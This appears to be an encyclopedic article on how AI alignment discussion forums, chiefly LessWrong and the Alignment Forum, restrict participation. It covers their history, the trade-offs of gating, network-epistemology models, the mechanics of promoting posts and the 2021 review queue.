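# Invitation-only and tiered spaces for AI alignment research discussion

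## The forums, and what it means for one to be closed

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A system can instead settle on something that only resembles the intended goal. For instance, a system trained on approving ratings may learn to earn the ratings without doing the work. Patrick LaVictoire, who introduced an early forum for the field in *Welcome new contributors* (2015), called this "getting stuck on some proxy for the real goal". He argued that such failures do more damage as machines grow more capable, so work on the theory should start before anyone has built those machines.

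Much of this research first appeared as posts and comments on web forums. One of these is the Alignment Forum, which everyone can read but where only members can post without review. Its team explained the choice of a forum in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). They wrote that journals or conferences might once have served a young field best, but a forum publishes at once, lets many readers rate a piece, and gives each piece a link that anyone can share. In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay set out plans for a dedicated journal and still listed a lack of suitable reviewers among the reasons why existing journals and machine learning conferences left gaps. They wrote that forums avoid this problem, but generally at the expense of "quality certification and institutional legitimacy". A forum can supply some of that certification itself by restricting who may post.

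### From LessWrong to the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is an open web forum on rationality and AI where anyone may submit posts, subject to moderation. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and others began in 2006. Yudkowsky moved to the new site in 2009 and started it off with a long series of daily essays. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had made less progress on AI safety than he hoped, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. The open forum was thus partly a way to find and train future researchers.

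Within a few years the site was losing its writers. The same history dates the peak of activity to 2011–13 and the low point to 2016–17. According to an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, by 2015 little remained of what the site had been in its best years. Oliver Habryka, the programmer who later rebuilt the site, wrote in *Lightcone Infrastructure* that activity in 2016 was about a quarter of its peak. He dated that peak to 2015, probably by mistake, since he also wrote that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had stopped maintaining the site around 2012.

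The explanations differ as well. Habryka blamed outdated software and a lack of dedicated moderators. The site's own history instead cites core members being busy with other projects or with the growing community in the San Francisco Bay Area, and prominent writers leaving for their own blogs, where they could write "without asking if it was within the bounds of Less Wrong". Neither account mentions an influx of poor contributions from newcomers, though a site without dedicated moderators would have had little defence against one.

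MIRI favoured turning LessWrong into a read-only archive. Habryka said he would try to revive it, and his team relaunched it in late 2017 on new software. He recalls that at the end of that attempt, highly rated users voted to continue under his management rather than archive the site. In *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019), Ruben Bloom noted that Habryka's team was the site's first full-time development team, and that activity had recovered and then held steady. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021.

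In March 2015, after several months of private use, MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public as a separate forum for technical work on alignment. Its subjects were mathematical, such as how an agent should decide when others can predict its choices, or how to build a machine that does not resist correction. LaVictoire explained in his welcome post that many of the early users had come from a closed email group on decision theory. MIRI wanted a place that outsiders could see and eventually join, so the forum, though restricted, was more open than the email group.

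The forum still placed considerable restrictions on who could take part and what they could discuss. MIRI planned to let non-members submit links to work they had published elsewhere. A link would need one Like from a member before members could reply to it, and two before the public could see it. People who submitted several good links to their own work would be invited to join. The organisers had taken advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians with its own graded privileges. General advances in machine learning, effective altruism and "non-technical philosophizing" were off-topic unless a writer tied them directly to the forum's core questions.

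The Alignment Forum replaced this site in 2018. Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong developer, announced a trial version on 10 July in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018). He wrote that the older forum was hard to maintain and hard to bring new researchers into, and that it served only one school of thought when several now needed to talk to each other. He added that alignment researchers had "at least some needs that are best met with a semi-private forum". The official launch followed on 29 October. Habryka (2018) described the design in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* as a balance between discussion among specialists, who share a great deal of background, and public discussion, through which newcomers learn and prove themselves. Everything on the new forum also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment. The team closed the older forum and imported its content.

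At launch, the organisers estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field, and gave the same range for the Forum's membership. Nearly three years later, the membership range was unchanged, but the 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!* warned professional alignment researchers that their job did not entitle them to membership, even if they were doing excellent work. On these figures, the Forum had become more selective relative to its field.

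The same document credited "several hundred researchers" with about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments since 2018. If membership never rose much above a hundred, most of these contributors were not members, and other people moved their work to the Forum, though some of it may have come over in the transfer from the older site. In August 2021 the team also began accepting direct submissions from non-members, which were reviewed before publication. In 2026 the Forum's information page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, still carried the 2021 text and its count of 50 to 100 members, so the count is a poor guide to current membership.

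In 2021 none of LessWrong's six broad topics accounted for more than 30% of its posts. From April 2022 posts about AI multiplied while the other topics stayed level, as a member of the LessWrong team reported in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022). The writer suggested that the causes included two alarming essays by Yudkowsky, the appearance of Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and training programmes that had begun producing full-time safety researchers. Some users asked why the team did not move all the AI posts to the Alignment Forum. The writer answered that the Forum was meant to hold a selection of especially good work that researchers could link to professionally, and that discussion of AI belonged on LessWrong as well. A further influx in 2023 led the moderators to tighten their standards for new users.

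The first LessWrong drew a little over 15,000 page views a day at its height. The operators counted 22 million page views for 2025, or at least 60,000 a day.

### The basic terms

A *gate* is any rule that limits who may read, write, vote, attend or invite others in a discussion space. A *tier* is one of several levels of access within a space. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are two tiers of one space, since they share accounts and a database but apply different rules.

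A *member* of the Alignment Forum can post there without review and promote other people's content. *Promotion* means moving a LessWrong post or comment onto the Alignment Forum, which members and administrators can do. Everything posted on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, which is called *crossposting*. *Karma* is the score that a post, comment or user receives from other users' votes. LessWrong displays two karma scores, a main one that combines votes from both sites and a smaller one that counts only votes on the Alignment Forum.

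Open forums also restrict participation. On LessWrong, a moderator checks a new user's first contribution before it appears (*first-post review*), and a *rate limit* caps how often a user may post or comment.

Every gate leads to two kinds of mistake: *false rejections*, which turn away worthwhile contributions, and *false acceptances*, which let in contributions that are not worthwhile. A stricter rule usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The Alignment Forum's administrators say they want researchers to trust that everything on the site will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives", which means false rejections. *Recourse* is what a rejected person can do about it, such as asking for reasons, appealing or trying another route.

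### Six permissions

People call a space closed when its organisers have refused them permission to read, write, vote, promote, invite or attend. Organisers can grant some of these permissions and withhold others. Promotion here means any way of bringing in an outsider's contribution without admitting the outsider, which is broader than its meaning on the Alignment Forum. Workshops, reading groups and channels on chat services such as Slack and Discord vary by organiser, so their entries describe a common arrangement.

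| Space | Read | Write | Vote | Promote | Invite | Attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open forum (LessWrong) | Anyone | Any account holder, subject to moderation | Account holders | Not needed | Not needed | No event |
| Alignment Forum | Anyone | Members directly; others after review | Members, and others whose work a member or administrator has promoted | Members and administrators | Administrators | No event |
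| Closed workshop | Participants, unless they publish afterwards | Participants | Usually nobody | Organisers, through the programme | Organisers | Invited people |
| Private Slack or Discord channel | People in the channel | People in the channel | Reactions, with no ranking | Anyone in the channel, by pasting material in | Administrators, sometimes any participant | People in the channel, if it holds calls |
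| Selected reading group | Participants; the texts are often public | Participants | Usually nobody | Organisers, through the choice of texts | Organisers, often from applicants | Selected participants |

Being able to read a forum makes the largest difference to an outsider. People who cannot post on the Alignment Forum can still follow an argument there, quote it and answer it on LessWrong. If the argument takes place in a private channel, they may not know about it, and so cannot point out an error in it or build on it.

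Voting is a less obvious restriction, and it drew an early complaint. Under the trial rules of 2018, a LessWrong user whose comment an administrator moved to the Alignment Forum gained the right to vote there, but not necessarily the right to post. One reader, replying to Arnold's announcement, hated the resulting "even more explicit status stratification" and asked the team at least to hide the marks that showed who had the special votes. The complaint was about visible rank, since this reader could see everything on the new forum, could comment on all of it through LessWrong, and had no wish to contribute to technical discussion. They rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialised forums, if users could choose which ones to see.

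The powers to promote and invite matter for a different reason, because they let some people decide for others. The Alignment Forum's administrators have compared its members to curators. They justify the high bar for membership partly because any member can put someone else's work in front of the whole Forum, so existing members have to trust a newcomer's judgement. A good author may not meet that test, and it is easy to mistake the refusal for a verdict on their research.

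A programme can restrict who attends and still publish its results. During the Alignment Forum's trial, participants in MIRI's Summer Fellows programme spent a day writing up their ideas and posted them to the site, where anyone could read them. So many posts arrived at once that several readers complained they could not digest them. The organisers had expected far fewer, since the previous year's attempt had produced about two.

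The type of space also doesn't determine how closed it is. *EleutherAI* (2022) describes the research group of that name as working mainly in public. Its members discussed alignment on the group's own server, turned many of those discussions into blog posts, and ran an alignment reading group with a curriculum adapted from an existing course on AI safety. A company's private channel might use the same software and syllabus but admit only staff.

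Organisers and critics can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether restricting access kept a worthwhile discussion alive or turned people who already knew one another into insiders.

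## Deciding what a gate should protect

Whether a gate is worth having depends on what the organisers want from it. In alignment research, they have wanted to do at least four things, which are to get good contributions, protect the time of a few experts, encourage candour, and keep potentially harmful results secret. These aims require different restrictions. An organiser who restricts the wrong permission still turns people away and may gain nothing.

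### Four aims

Organisers who want to raise the quality of contributions restrict writing or promotion. They can leave reading open, since people who only read cannot lower the standard. They can also judge each piece instead of each person, by reviewing posts before they appear or promoting good comments from anyone. That takes more work than keeping a list of trusted authors, but it lets a stranger contribute a good idea.

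Protecting experts' attention is a separate problem, because even a harmless contribution can take more time than it is worth. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, argued that technical mailing lists must be willing to exclude even "kindly but technically uninformed folks" if anyone is to get work done. An organiser can often protect experts' time without excluding people entirely, by giving experts their own page and letting everyone else talk elsewhere. The Alignment Forum works partly this way, since members who read only that site don't see LessWrong comments that nobody has promoted.

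Candid discussion requires limits on who can read it. People who want to try out a half-formed idea or criticise a funder need to know who is listening, and they cannot learn this from a rule about who may post. Any future employer can read a member's rash remark on the Alignment Forum. This is a practical worry. In 2021 a doctoral student in machine learning wrote that candidates for professorships kept quiet about long-term AI safety in their job talks because they knew they would lose the offer if they mentioned it. Organisers who want candour need a small group, an agreement about what participants may repeat, and members they can trust to keep it. They may reasonably choose a discreet person over a more brilliant one who gossips.

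Secrecy also requires restricting who can read the material, with tighter control over who holds it and who may pass it on. MIRI adopted such a policy in November 2018. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced the policy in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), and MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) later described it as covering the institute's research overall. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Soares as saying that most results would remain "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually decide to release results when it expected publishing them to have a particular safety benefit.

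This differs from gating for quality, where a forum moderator decides whether a post is good enough to show people. MIRI asked whether sharing a result would do more good than harm, and even its best work could fail that test. An author whom a moderator rejects can improve the post and try again, but an outsider can't make someone else's result safer to share by writing something better. MIRI also saw no conflict between private research and public discussion. The Alignment Forum had opened less than four weeks before the announcement, and MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported the new policy alongside a list of new public posts on decision theory and on machines that accept correction.

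When research is kept secret, outsiders can no longer check it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought MIRI's move to secrecy was useful at least because it would generate data about the consequences, but little of that data could reach him. MIRI wrote that its research had "continued apace" in 2018, but outsiders could compare that claim only with the results MIRI had chosen to release. OpenAI expected to face the same choice and predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

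### The case for closing

Most arguments for closing a discussion forum concern quality and attention. Yudkowsky made an influential one in a 2009 essay that compared a good online community to a well-kept garden. People join for the conversation, then someone arrives who lowers its quality. He does the most harm if he writes a great deal, or writes just well enough that others feel obliged to correct him. Existing members stay because they have already invested in the community, but fewer good newcomers join. A second poor contributor gives the first someone to talk to. The members with the highest standards then begin to leave, since they have the best alternatives, and the average quality falls further.

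Yudkowsky thought communities let this happen because each new offender seemed too minor to justify censorship, and because members disliked giving anyone the power to exclude. In his view, moderators who waited until the damage was undeniable acted too late. He wrote that he had seen rationalist communities die because they trusted their moderators too little.

His evidence was his own experience of Usenet, mailing lists and forums, and other people remember different failures. One LessWrong commenter had seen users ruin communities by voting down anyone they disagreed with, and moderators ruin them by using their powers to help friends. LessWrong's own decline fits the theory poorly, since neither account of it blames poor contributors.

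The argument is also a better case for moderation than for membership. In 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* invited any reader to edit an editorial about the Iraq War, and within two days vandals had overrun it with obscenity. Wikipedia faces similar vandalism but still lets anyone edit, because it has an elaborate system for undoing damage. Yudkowsky's own remedy in 2009 was for LessWrong's users to vote down bad comments while the site stayed open. *Walled Gardens Need Environmental Gates*, a reply to his essay, points out that even bans have a drawback he passed over, because they separate people from those who could have taught them to do better.

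He also took comfort in the fact that people who dislike a moderator can leave. That works where there are many forums, but a researcher turned away from the main forum for a small field may have nowhere comparable to go.

Yudkowsky's earlier essay on evaporative cooling also concerns who leaves a group first. Physicists cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Yudkowsky suggested that something similar happens to a group after a shock, such as a failed prophecy. The more sceptical members leave, nobody remains to restrain the others, and the group becomes more extreme even though no individual has changed much. He gave the example of a mailing list where a small faction insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians quit or stopped posting, and the list's politics moved left.

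Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* contains arguments for and against a gate. In favour of one, he cited the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a science makes real progress only once its practitioners stop explaining themselves to outsiders. He added that open conversation on the internet "degenerates fast". But his main advice was to tolerate dissent and to delay an expulsion until well after it seems justified, although two years later he warned moderators against waiting.

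The two pieces of advice are compatible if moderators can tell a dissenter from a bad contributor. Yudkowsky thought they usually could. He guessed, without data, that when users hesitate to vote down a comment because they fear they merely disagree with it, the comment is poor nine times out of ten. The hard cases for a research forum are unfamiliar arguments that look like bad ones.

The evidence that failed prophecies strengthen belief is also weaker than it seemed in 2007. In a 2011 *Slate* article that a reader of the essay later quoted, Vaughan Bell wrote that none of the follow-up studies had found the surge in recruitment that the classic study predicted, and that most of the groups made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. The most sceptical members may still leave a group first, but failed prophecies are poor evidence that they do.

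The strongest evidence about alignment researchers comes from Habryka. He wrote in 2021 that his team consulted researchers before launching the Alignment Forum, and that almost all of them said they would not take part in an open online forum because the quality of such places was so low. He said the restriction was almost the whole value of the site for them. If he is right, a more open forum would have attracted few of its intended authors, so being able to reply to them would have been of little use.

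Habryka was defending the Forum against a complaint more than two years after its launch, and he did not say how many people the team had asked or how it had put the question. The researchers had also told him what they expected to do, which is weaker evidence than what they did. In the same exchange he said the team had joined the Forum to LessWrong partly because many of the researchers it most wanted were already checking LessWrong often, so they were evidently willing to at least read an open forum. But the team did not invent the reason afterwards, since Arnold had given a similar one in his 2018 announcement.

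In the same discussion, one of the people who had helped design the Forum worried that an open Alignment Forum might go well for a while and then slowly get worse, until its moderators had to restrict it. He thought it much easier to open a forum later than to close one, because closing it would mean hard decisions about people who were already there. Habryka made a similar point when he explained why the Forum offered no trial memberships. He said that people hate having something taken away, and he expected anyone refused after a trial to be angry even if the team had warned them.

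A forum can tighten its rules later, as LessWrong did in 2023, but opening up later may be harder than the designer supposed. Arnold complained that it was hard to bring new researchers into MIRI's earlier, restricted forum. *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure* models how willingly researchers share knowledge. In the model, a research network can settle into either of two stable states, one large and open, the other small and closed. A modest shock can tip the network from open to closed, and because the closed state is also stable, slightly relaxing the rules might not be enough to reopen it. The model is simple and the paper acknowledges its limitations, but it shows how a founder who closes a forum as a precaution could find the decision difficult to undo. After reading more of the discussion, the designer came to think that outsiders should have an easier way to take part, though he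 did not know how to provide one without a lot of extra work.

### The case against closing

The most obvious drawback of a gate is losing people who would have contributed. A forum's members can't easily see this loss, because they can judge only the posts that get written. Gatekeepers' mistakes are also unlikely to be random, since they are best at judging the work they know. Habryka conceded in 2021 that he and the other moderators might have a blind spot for transparency research, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained model. Machine learning journals readily published such work, so much of it happened out of his view.

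The organisers answer that outsiders can still post on LessWrong, where members can find and promote their work. That greatly reduces the damage from excluding them if members look there and outsiders know to post there. Several people in the 2021 discussion, including one member of the Forum, had not known that members regularly promoted comments from LessWrong.

A gate can also cause a group to lose its dissenters. Philip Trammell's *But have they engaged with the arguments* describes how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and each reader has a 90% chance of accepting each step, independently of the others. Only about 35% of readers will accept all ten. The rest object to different steps, so about nine in ten readers reject any particular objection. The believers can truthfully say that almost everyone finds each sceptic's reason unconvincing,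 even though most readers have rejected the conclusion.

A membership rule can make this worse. If organisers choose members for a long record of good work on a problem, they choose from people who found the case for working on it convincing. People who dropped out at the third step rarely build such a record.

Habryka described a related process in *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists* (2023), which discusses why some effective altruists and rationalists end up with extreme beliefs. He wrote that people who do not want to meet a group's demanding standard leave, which raises the standard for those who remain. Often the group also becomes too small to keep going. He was writing about groups whose members compete to show devotion. A forum that selects for technical skill need not become one, but it comes closer if its members start to treat agreement as a sign of skill.

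The remaining drawback is damage to reputation. The doctoral student who wrote about job talks had applied to the Alignment Forum without success, and he feared that the forum would look like an "old boys' club". Many academics already considered AI safety a fringe concern. He expected them to take it less seriously if they learned they could not post on its main forum and could reach it only through a site about rationality.

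Habryka replied that most academic discussion is closed, and that posting on LessWrong is far easier than publishing in a journal. Another participant distinguished between reading and writing. They said the Forum had made alignment discussion much easier for the public to read than most academic discussion, but academics would still see it as harder to write for, since anyone may submit a paper to a journal. Both sides were predicting how academics would react without having asked them.

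### When less communication helps

A gate also changes who hears what, and some philosophers of science have argued that a group can do better when its members hear less. Zollman illustrated the idea in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) with four medical researchers. They have an old treatment they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. Using the old treatment yields no information about the new one. The researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 respectively. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one.

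Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, anyone who hears one such result multiplies their odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If all four researchers hear both results, they multiply their odds by four ninths. The most optimistic researcher began at odds of about 1.94 to 1 and is now at 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46. Nobody thinks the new treatment is probably better any more, so nobody tests it again, and the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

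If the optimist had known her own result but not her colleague's unlucky one, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56. She would have run another test, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Researchers who formed a ring and heard only from their two neighbours reached the truth more often, but more slowly, than researchers who all heard from one another. When he tested every possible network of up to six people, networks with fewer links were generally slower but more reliable. He concluded that a community that wants accuracy above all should prefer more isolated members, while better-connected groups suit cases where speed matters or where the first guesses are probably close to the truth.

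*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) uses the same kind of simulation with a wider range of settings. Zollman had made the two options almost identical, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. With ten researchers, each making 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below 2% when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Smaller batches of data increased the advantage and larger groups reduced it. With 100 researchers and Zollman's success rates, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected group.

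Fewer links therefore helped only when a few researchers, each with little data, were comparing two theories that were hard to tell apart. In other cases, fewer links slowed everyone down with no benefit. Rosenstock and colleagues said that their results should lower confidence in the effect's importance "to some degree", but noted that two experiments with human subjects had given some evidence for something similar.

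Other models give different answers, depending on their assumptions. Connected groups can do better than rings if researchers often try the less promising option on their own initiative, or if some participants are biased and trying to sway the rest. In *Testimonial Norms*, which allows for scientists misunderstanding one another, insular communities make discoveries faster but pass them on less accurately. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) adds a wish to agree with one's colleagues, which generally makes people less likely to choose the better option. Zollman (2012), in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, concluded that more contact often, but not always, helps a group reach agreement and truth.

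In these models, a small group with little evidence can agree too early because everyone reacted to the same misleading result. Alignment research in 2018 was a small field with few decisive experiments, so this risk may well have applied to it. But the models offer little support for a members' forum that everyone can read, because such a forum brings several schools of thought together and adds links between them. Zollman's result, where it holds, favours several groups that work apart for a while and then compare findings, which is closer to a set of separate workshops or private channels.

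*Network Structure, Efficiency, and Performance in WikiProjects* (2018) summarises experiments in which people did worst in self-organised networks, possibly because a few participants had far more connections than others. Groups that grow by personal invitation may have the same weakness.

None of these models can be used to decide whether to restrict access to protect quality or attention, which are most organisers' aims. Zollman's simulated researchers are honest, interpret every result correctly, and have time for all the evidence that reaches them. Keeping people out of the simulation therefore has drawbacks but can't improve quality or save attention.

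Even to keep a community from agreeing too early, Rosenstock and colleagues preferred other remedies to cutting communication. Some members can keep working on an unpopular theory, or the community can set a standard for how much evidence it needs before treating a question as settled. Either would let everyone see all the data, and a forum could adopt both without turning anybody away.

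## Moving posts and comments between an open and a members' forum

How well LessWrong works as a way into the Alignment Forum depends on the software connecting the two sites and on how often members promote LessWrong posts and comments.

### One database, two views

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share accounts and a database, so anyone with a LessWrong account can log in to the Alignment Forum, though nonmembers see the label "not a member" in the corner of the page. The Alignment Forum displays only the posts and comments tagged as its content, while LessWrong displays all of them. One reader of the 2018 trial version thought of the Forum as a filter ("restrict LW to this set of people") and hoped that every user would one day be able to build their own filter.

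An item can get the tag in four ways:

1. A member posts or comments on the Alignment Forum. The software adds the tag automatically, and crossposting needs no further step, because LessWrong displays tagged and untagged items alike.
2. A member or an administrator promotes something that is already on LessWrong.
3. A member answers an untagged LessWrong comment with a tagged reply. The software then tags the comment as well.
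4. A non-member submits something on the Alignment Forum itself, and an administrator accepts it. The team added this route in August 2021.

Under the trial rules in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, only an administrator could tag an outsider's LessWrong comment for the Alignment Forum. By the launch that October, members could do so too.

A tagged post also has a second karma score, which counts only votes from people who can vote on the Alignment Forum. If every vote counted equally, a post with 30 votes from ordinary LessWrong users and 12 from Forum voters would show 42 on LessWrong, with a small 12 beside it, and only the 12 on the Forum. The team wanted the Forum score to reflect what technical researchers thought of a post. A post that is popular with LessWrong's general readers may therefore rank low on the Forum.

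According to a reply beneath the AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ, non-members whose work someone has promoted can add to that second number with their votes and earn Alignment Forum karma. In the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team promises that these non-members keep full ownership of a promoted piece and can respond directly to comments on it.

Separate scores may help with one complaint about open forums. A critic who mostly stayed out of the discussion on LessWrong said they did not want votes to pull their research taste towards the site's average. Someone who reads only the Forum is less exposed to that influence. But the critic also shared the trial reader's dislike of visible rank, and objected to the Forum's special karma and the omega symbols that mark it. They said this was not their top reason for staying away, and also cited the effort of writing for readers who expected polished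 prose.

### A stranger's comment on a member's post

Suppose a member posts an argument on the Alignment Forum, and it appears on LessWrong at the same time. Someone with an ordinary LessWrong account points out a gap in the argument in a comment. Other LessWrong users can read the comment, vote on it and reply, but a member who reads only the Forum sees the argument without the objection.

Any member can promote the comment to the Forum. If a member responds to it with a tagged reply, the comment crosses automatically so that Forum readers can see what the reply is answering. If no member does either, the objection stays on LessWrong, where the post's author may not find it. Habryka said in 2021 that relevant, high-quality comments usually reached the Forum within a day, and that non-members could think of LessWrong as a public moderation queue. When a reader asked during the trial whether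 LessWrong replies would reach Forum authors' inboxes, the developers said they were still working out the best approach, but that Forum posters wanted LessWrong comments to be easier to find.

Some time after the launch, an administrator had the impression that most non-members' comments on the Forum had been moved there because a member wanted to reply to them. This favours comments that start an argument. If a non-member corrects a mistake and the author fixes it without replying, the correction may never be moved to the Forum.

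Co-authors who were not members also could not answer comments on their own posts. The software let a post's main author do so without membership, but the developers had not extended this to co-authors. The doctoral student who complained about the Forum in 2021 had co-written a review of research on interpretable machine learning, with summaries of 70 papers, and his co-author, a member, had posted it. The student could not reply to comments or edit the text, so his co-author corrected the typos and handled the discussion. A moderator offered to promote anything the student wrote beneath the LessWrong copy. Habryka called the inability to reply a bug and said he would fix it that night. He was less sure about editing, because the team would have to decide how much access each co-author should have.

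### An outsider's post

Before August 2021, an outsider could only publish a post on LessWrong and hope that someone would promote it to the members' forum. The launch FAQ was inconsistent about who could do this. One answer said all members could, while another mentioned only moderators. In a later exchange, an administrator listed the eight people who could actually move a non-member's post. Other members could press a button to suggest a post, and one administrator, Vaniver, usually handled the suggestions and had the final say. By 2021 Habryka was saying that every member could promote posts, so either the team had changed the rule or he was simplifying.

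The administrator gave this list in reply to a contributor who could not understand why only one of their posts, a comparison of decision theories, had been promoted to the Forum. The contributor thought three others were more relevant, and could not tell whether all the moderators had read and rejected them or nobody had looked. The administrator thought nobody had looked. A person who could promote posts agreed, and said that he did so "pretty haphazardly". He wasn't sure he had ever promoted a post he didn't know about before it appeared. He presumably knew about those posts because he knew their authors, which is discouraging for contributors he doesn't know.

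The contributor asked for an explanation of how promotion worked or more control over it, and otherwise wanted the team to take all their work off the Forum. Haphazard promotion could harm even a contributor whose work was promoted, because visitors to their Forum profile would see an arbitrary selection and might judge their whole output by it.

It also makes false rejections very hard to count. A journal rejection is an editor's decision that the author knows about, but when everyone overlooks a LessWrong post, nobody has decided anything, and the author sees the same result as if eight people had read and disliked it.

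### Who does the promoting

In principle, all members of the Forum share the work of promoting posts and comments, but Habryka said in 2021 that a few users did almost all of it and most did very little. He was answering a participant who was surprised to hear members described as curators. The participant occasionally promoted a comment, had never promoted anyone else's post, and sometimes used the button to suggest a post when they weren't confident enough to promote it themselves.

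This work can stop when the few people who do it are busy. A moderator replying to the question *How does one get invited to the alignment forum* said that for a period "no one was paying active attention to promoting comments or posts", or to adding users, and that he would soon take this on. He expected to choose new members by whether he would reliably promote their comments. A lapse in promotion therefore also held back people hoping to join that way.

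Most members rarely promoted anything, which weakens the argument that membership must be hard to get because members can promote. Under the earlier arrangement, eight people could move posts and the rest could only suggest them, which shows that the software could separate posting from promoting. The team could have let more people post freely while leaving promotion to a trusted few. Habryka replied that members still have the power to promote even if they seldom use it, so the team has to be careful about whom it gives that power to. This is a reasonable worry about promotion, but it doesn't explain why anyone allowed to post must also be able to promote.

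### What visitors saw

Many outsiders could not have guessed that they were supposed to comment on LessWrong. In 2021, visitors who weren't logged in saw a comment box below each Alignment Forum post. If they wrote a comment and pressed Submit, the site asked them to log in. If they then logged in but weren't members, the box disappeared, with no obvious way to recover the text. Habryka thought a code change had introduced the fault, called it a terrible experience and promised to fix it. People could also complete an ordinary registration on the sign-up page without learning that they would not be able to comment.

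One Forum author considered ending his posts with a link to the LessWrong copy so that outsiders would know where to reply. He believed the Forum's software would change the link into a Forum link, and planned to avoid this by hiding the address behind a link shortener.

The team had explained the arrangement in a FAQ on the front page. One member said they had read plenty of posts on the Forum without noticing it. Another participant thought that people who didn't read the manual were to blame for their own confusion. Others replied that users often don't know they have misunderstood something, and that the site should explain the rule when someone tries to comment. They were probably right, since even some members had not known that LessWrong comments were regularly moved to the Forum.

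One suggested remedy was to add a line beneath every post telling non-members to comment on LessWrong. Its proposer recognized that this would tie alignment research more closely to a rationality forum, an association the doctoral student feared would put academics off. Habryka agreed that the team had explained the system badly, but he called the relationship between the two sites "a bit of a delicate balance".

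### The designs the team turned down

The most obvious alternative was a separate alignment website. Habryka said earlier alignment forums had usually failed because they never attracted enough regular participants, and he expected that the Alignment Forum would have failed without LessWrong. It is hard to get people to check several sites often. A separate site would also have needed its own engineering and moderation, and his team was already overstretched.

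A survey during the trial gives his argument some support. The 34 respondents predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day, which is not much for a separate site. The team also asked whether the link with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant that it didn't matter and higher numbers meant more. The average was 3.7 and the median 3, and only one person answered below 3. If all 34 answered the question, at least 17 chose exactly 3. But the team surveyed only people it had invited to the trial, so the results are weak evidence about academics who had never heard of LessWrong.

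The student suggested splitting the Forum into separate channels for members and newcomers, so that members could find new work without visiting LessWrong. Habryka thought the relationship between the sites was worth reconsidering from time to time, but he wanted a small dedicated team before making such a large change. He also thought LessWrong's culture, despite its flaws, was a healthy setting for alignment research.

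A submission queue, in which authors send in work and a moderator accepts or rejects it, would have been more familiar from journals and many websites. Habryka objected that giving feedback on every item would take an estimated two or three people working full time, and that rejecting items without reasons would make people angry. He also objected that an author might spend dozens of hours on a post before finding out whether anyone would ever see it, which he said people often gave as a main reason for avoiding journals. On LessWrong, an author gets readers and votes straight away, and promotion is a bonus.

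He conceded that this works badly for people who don't value an audience on LessWrong. They do all the work up front, with less certainty than an ordinary queue would give them and less recourse than a journal offers. He thought the student was a good example and that the team needed to think harder about such users.

The student disputed the claim about anger, arguing that people without any recourse are already angry and that a little recourse should make them less so, provided the moderators say clearly what to expect. If the rule is one sentence of explanation on request, an author who gets one sentence has no grounds to feel cheated. This seems more convincing than Habryka's prediction, which assumed that authors would compare a brief rejection with detailed feedback. They might equally compare it with the silence they were getting at the time.

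Both men were guessing how much work a queue would involve. Habryka said he answered one or two promotion requests a month through the site's chat button and could handle ten times as many. But the student had never known what the button was for, and his co-author had switched it off years earlier and forgotten about it. Requests may have been rare because few people knew they could make one.

The team had also considered trial memberships, but it expected them to need a lot of moderation and to anger people who failed, who would also lose access to the discussion. The student asked how losing access could be worse than never having had it. He also suspected, perhaps unfairly, that a community unwilling to hold trials was not interested in growing.

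Another participant proposed copying Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers where experienced users work through a review queue. This would have sped up reviews and taken work off the administrators. Habryka preferred to have his own staff run a queue for a few months first, to learn what went wrong before asking volunteers to help. A few members were already doing nearly all the promoting, so it was also uncertain whether many would volunteer. Another option is to pay reviewers, as the organisers of a planned academic journal, announced in *An alignment journal coming soon*, intend to do.

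### The review queue

By the end of the 2021 discussion, Habryka was leaning towards a queue after all. He thought his team could probably manage one and said he would drop it if he was wrong. The version the team introduced that August combined the two approaches. A non-member can post or comment on the Alignment Forum itself. The submission goes into a review queue and also appears on LessWrong, whatever the reviewers decide. The team promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence explaining any rejection, the length the student had given as an example.

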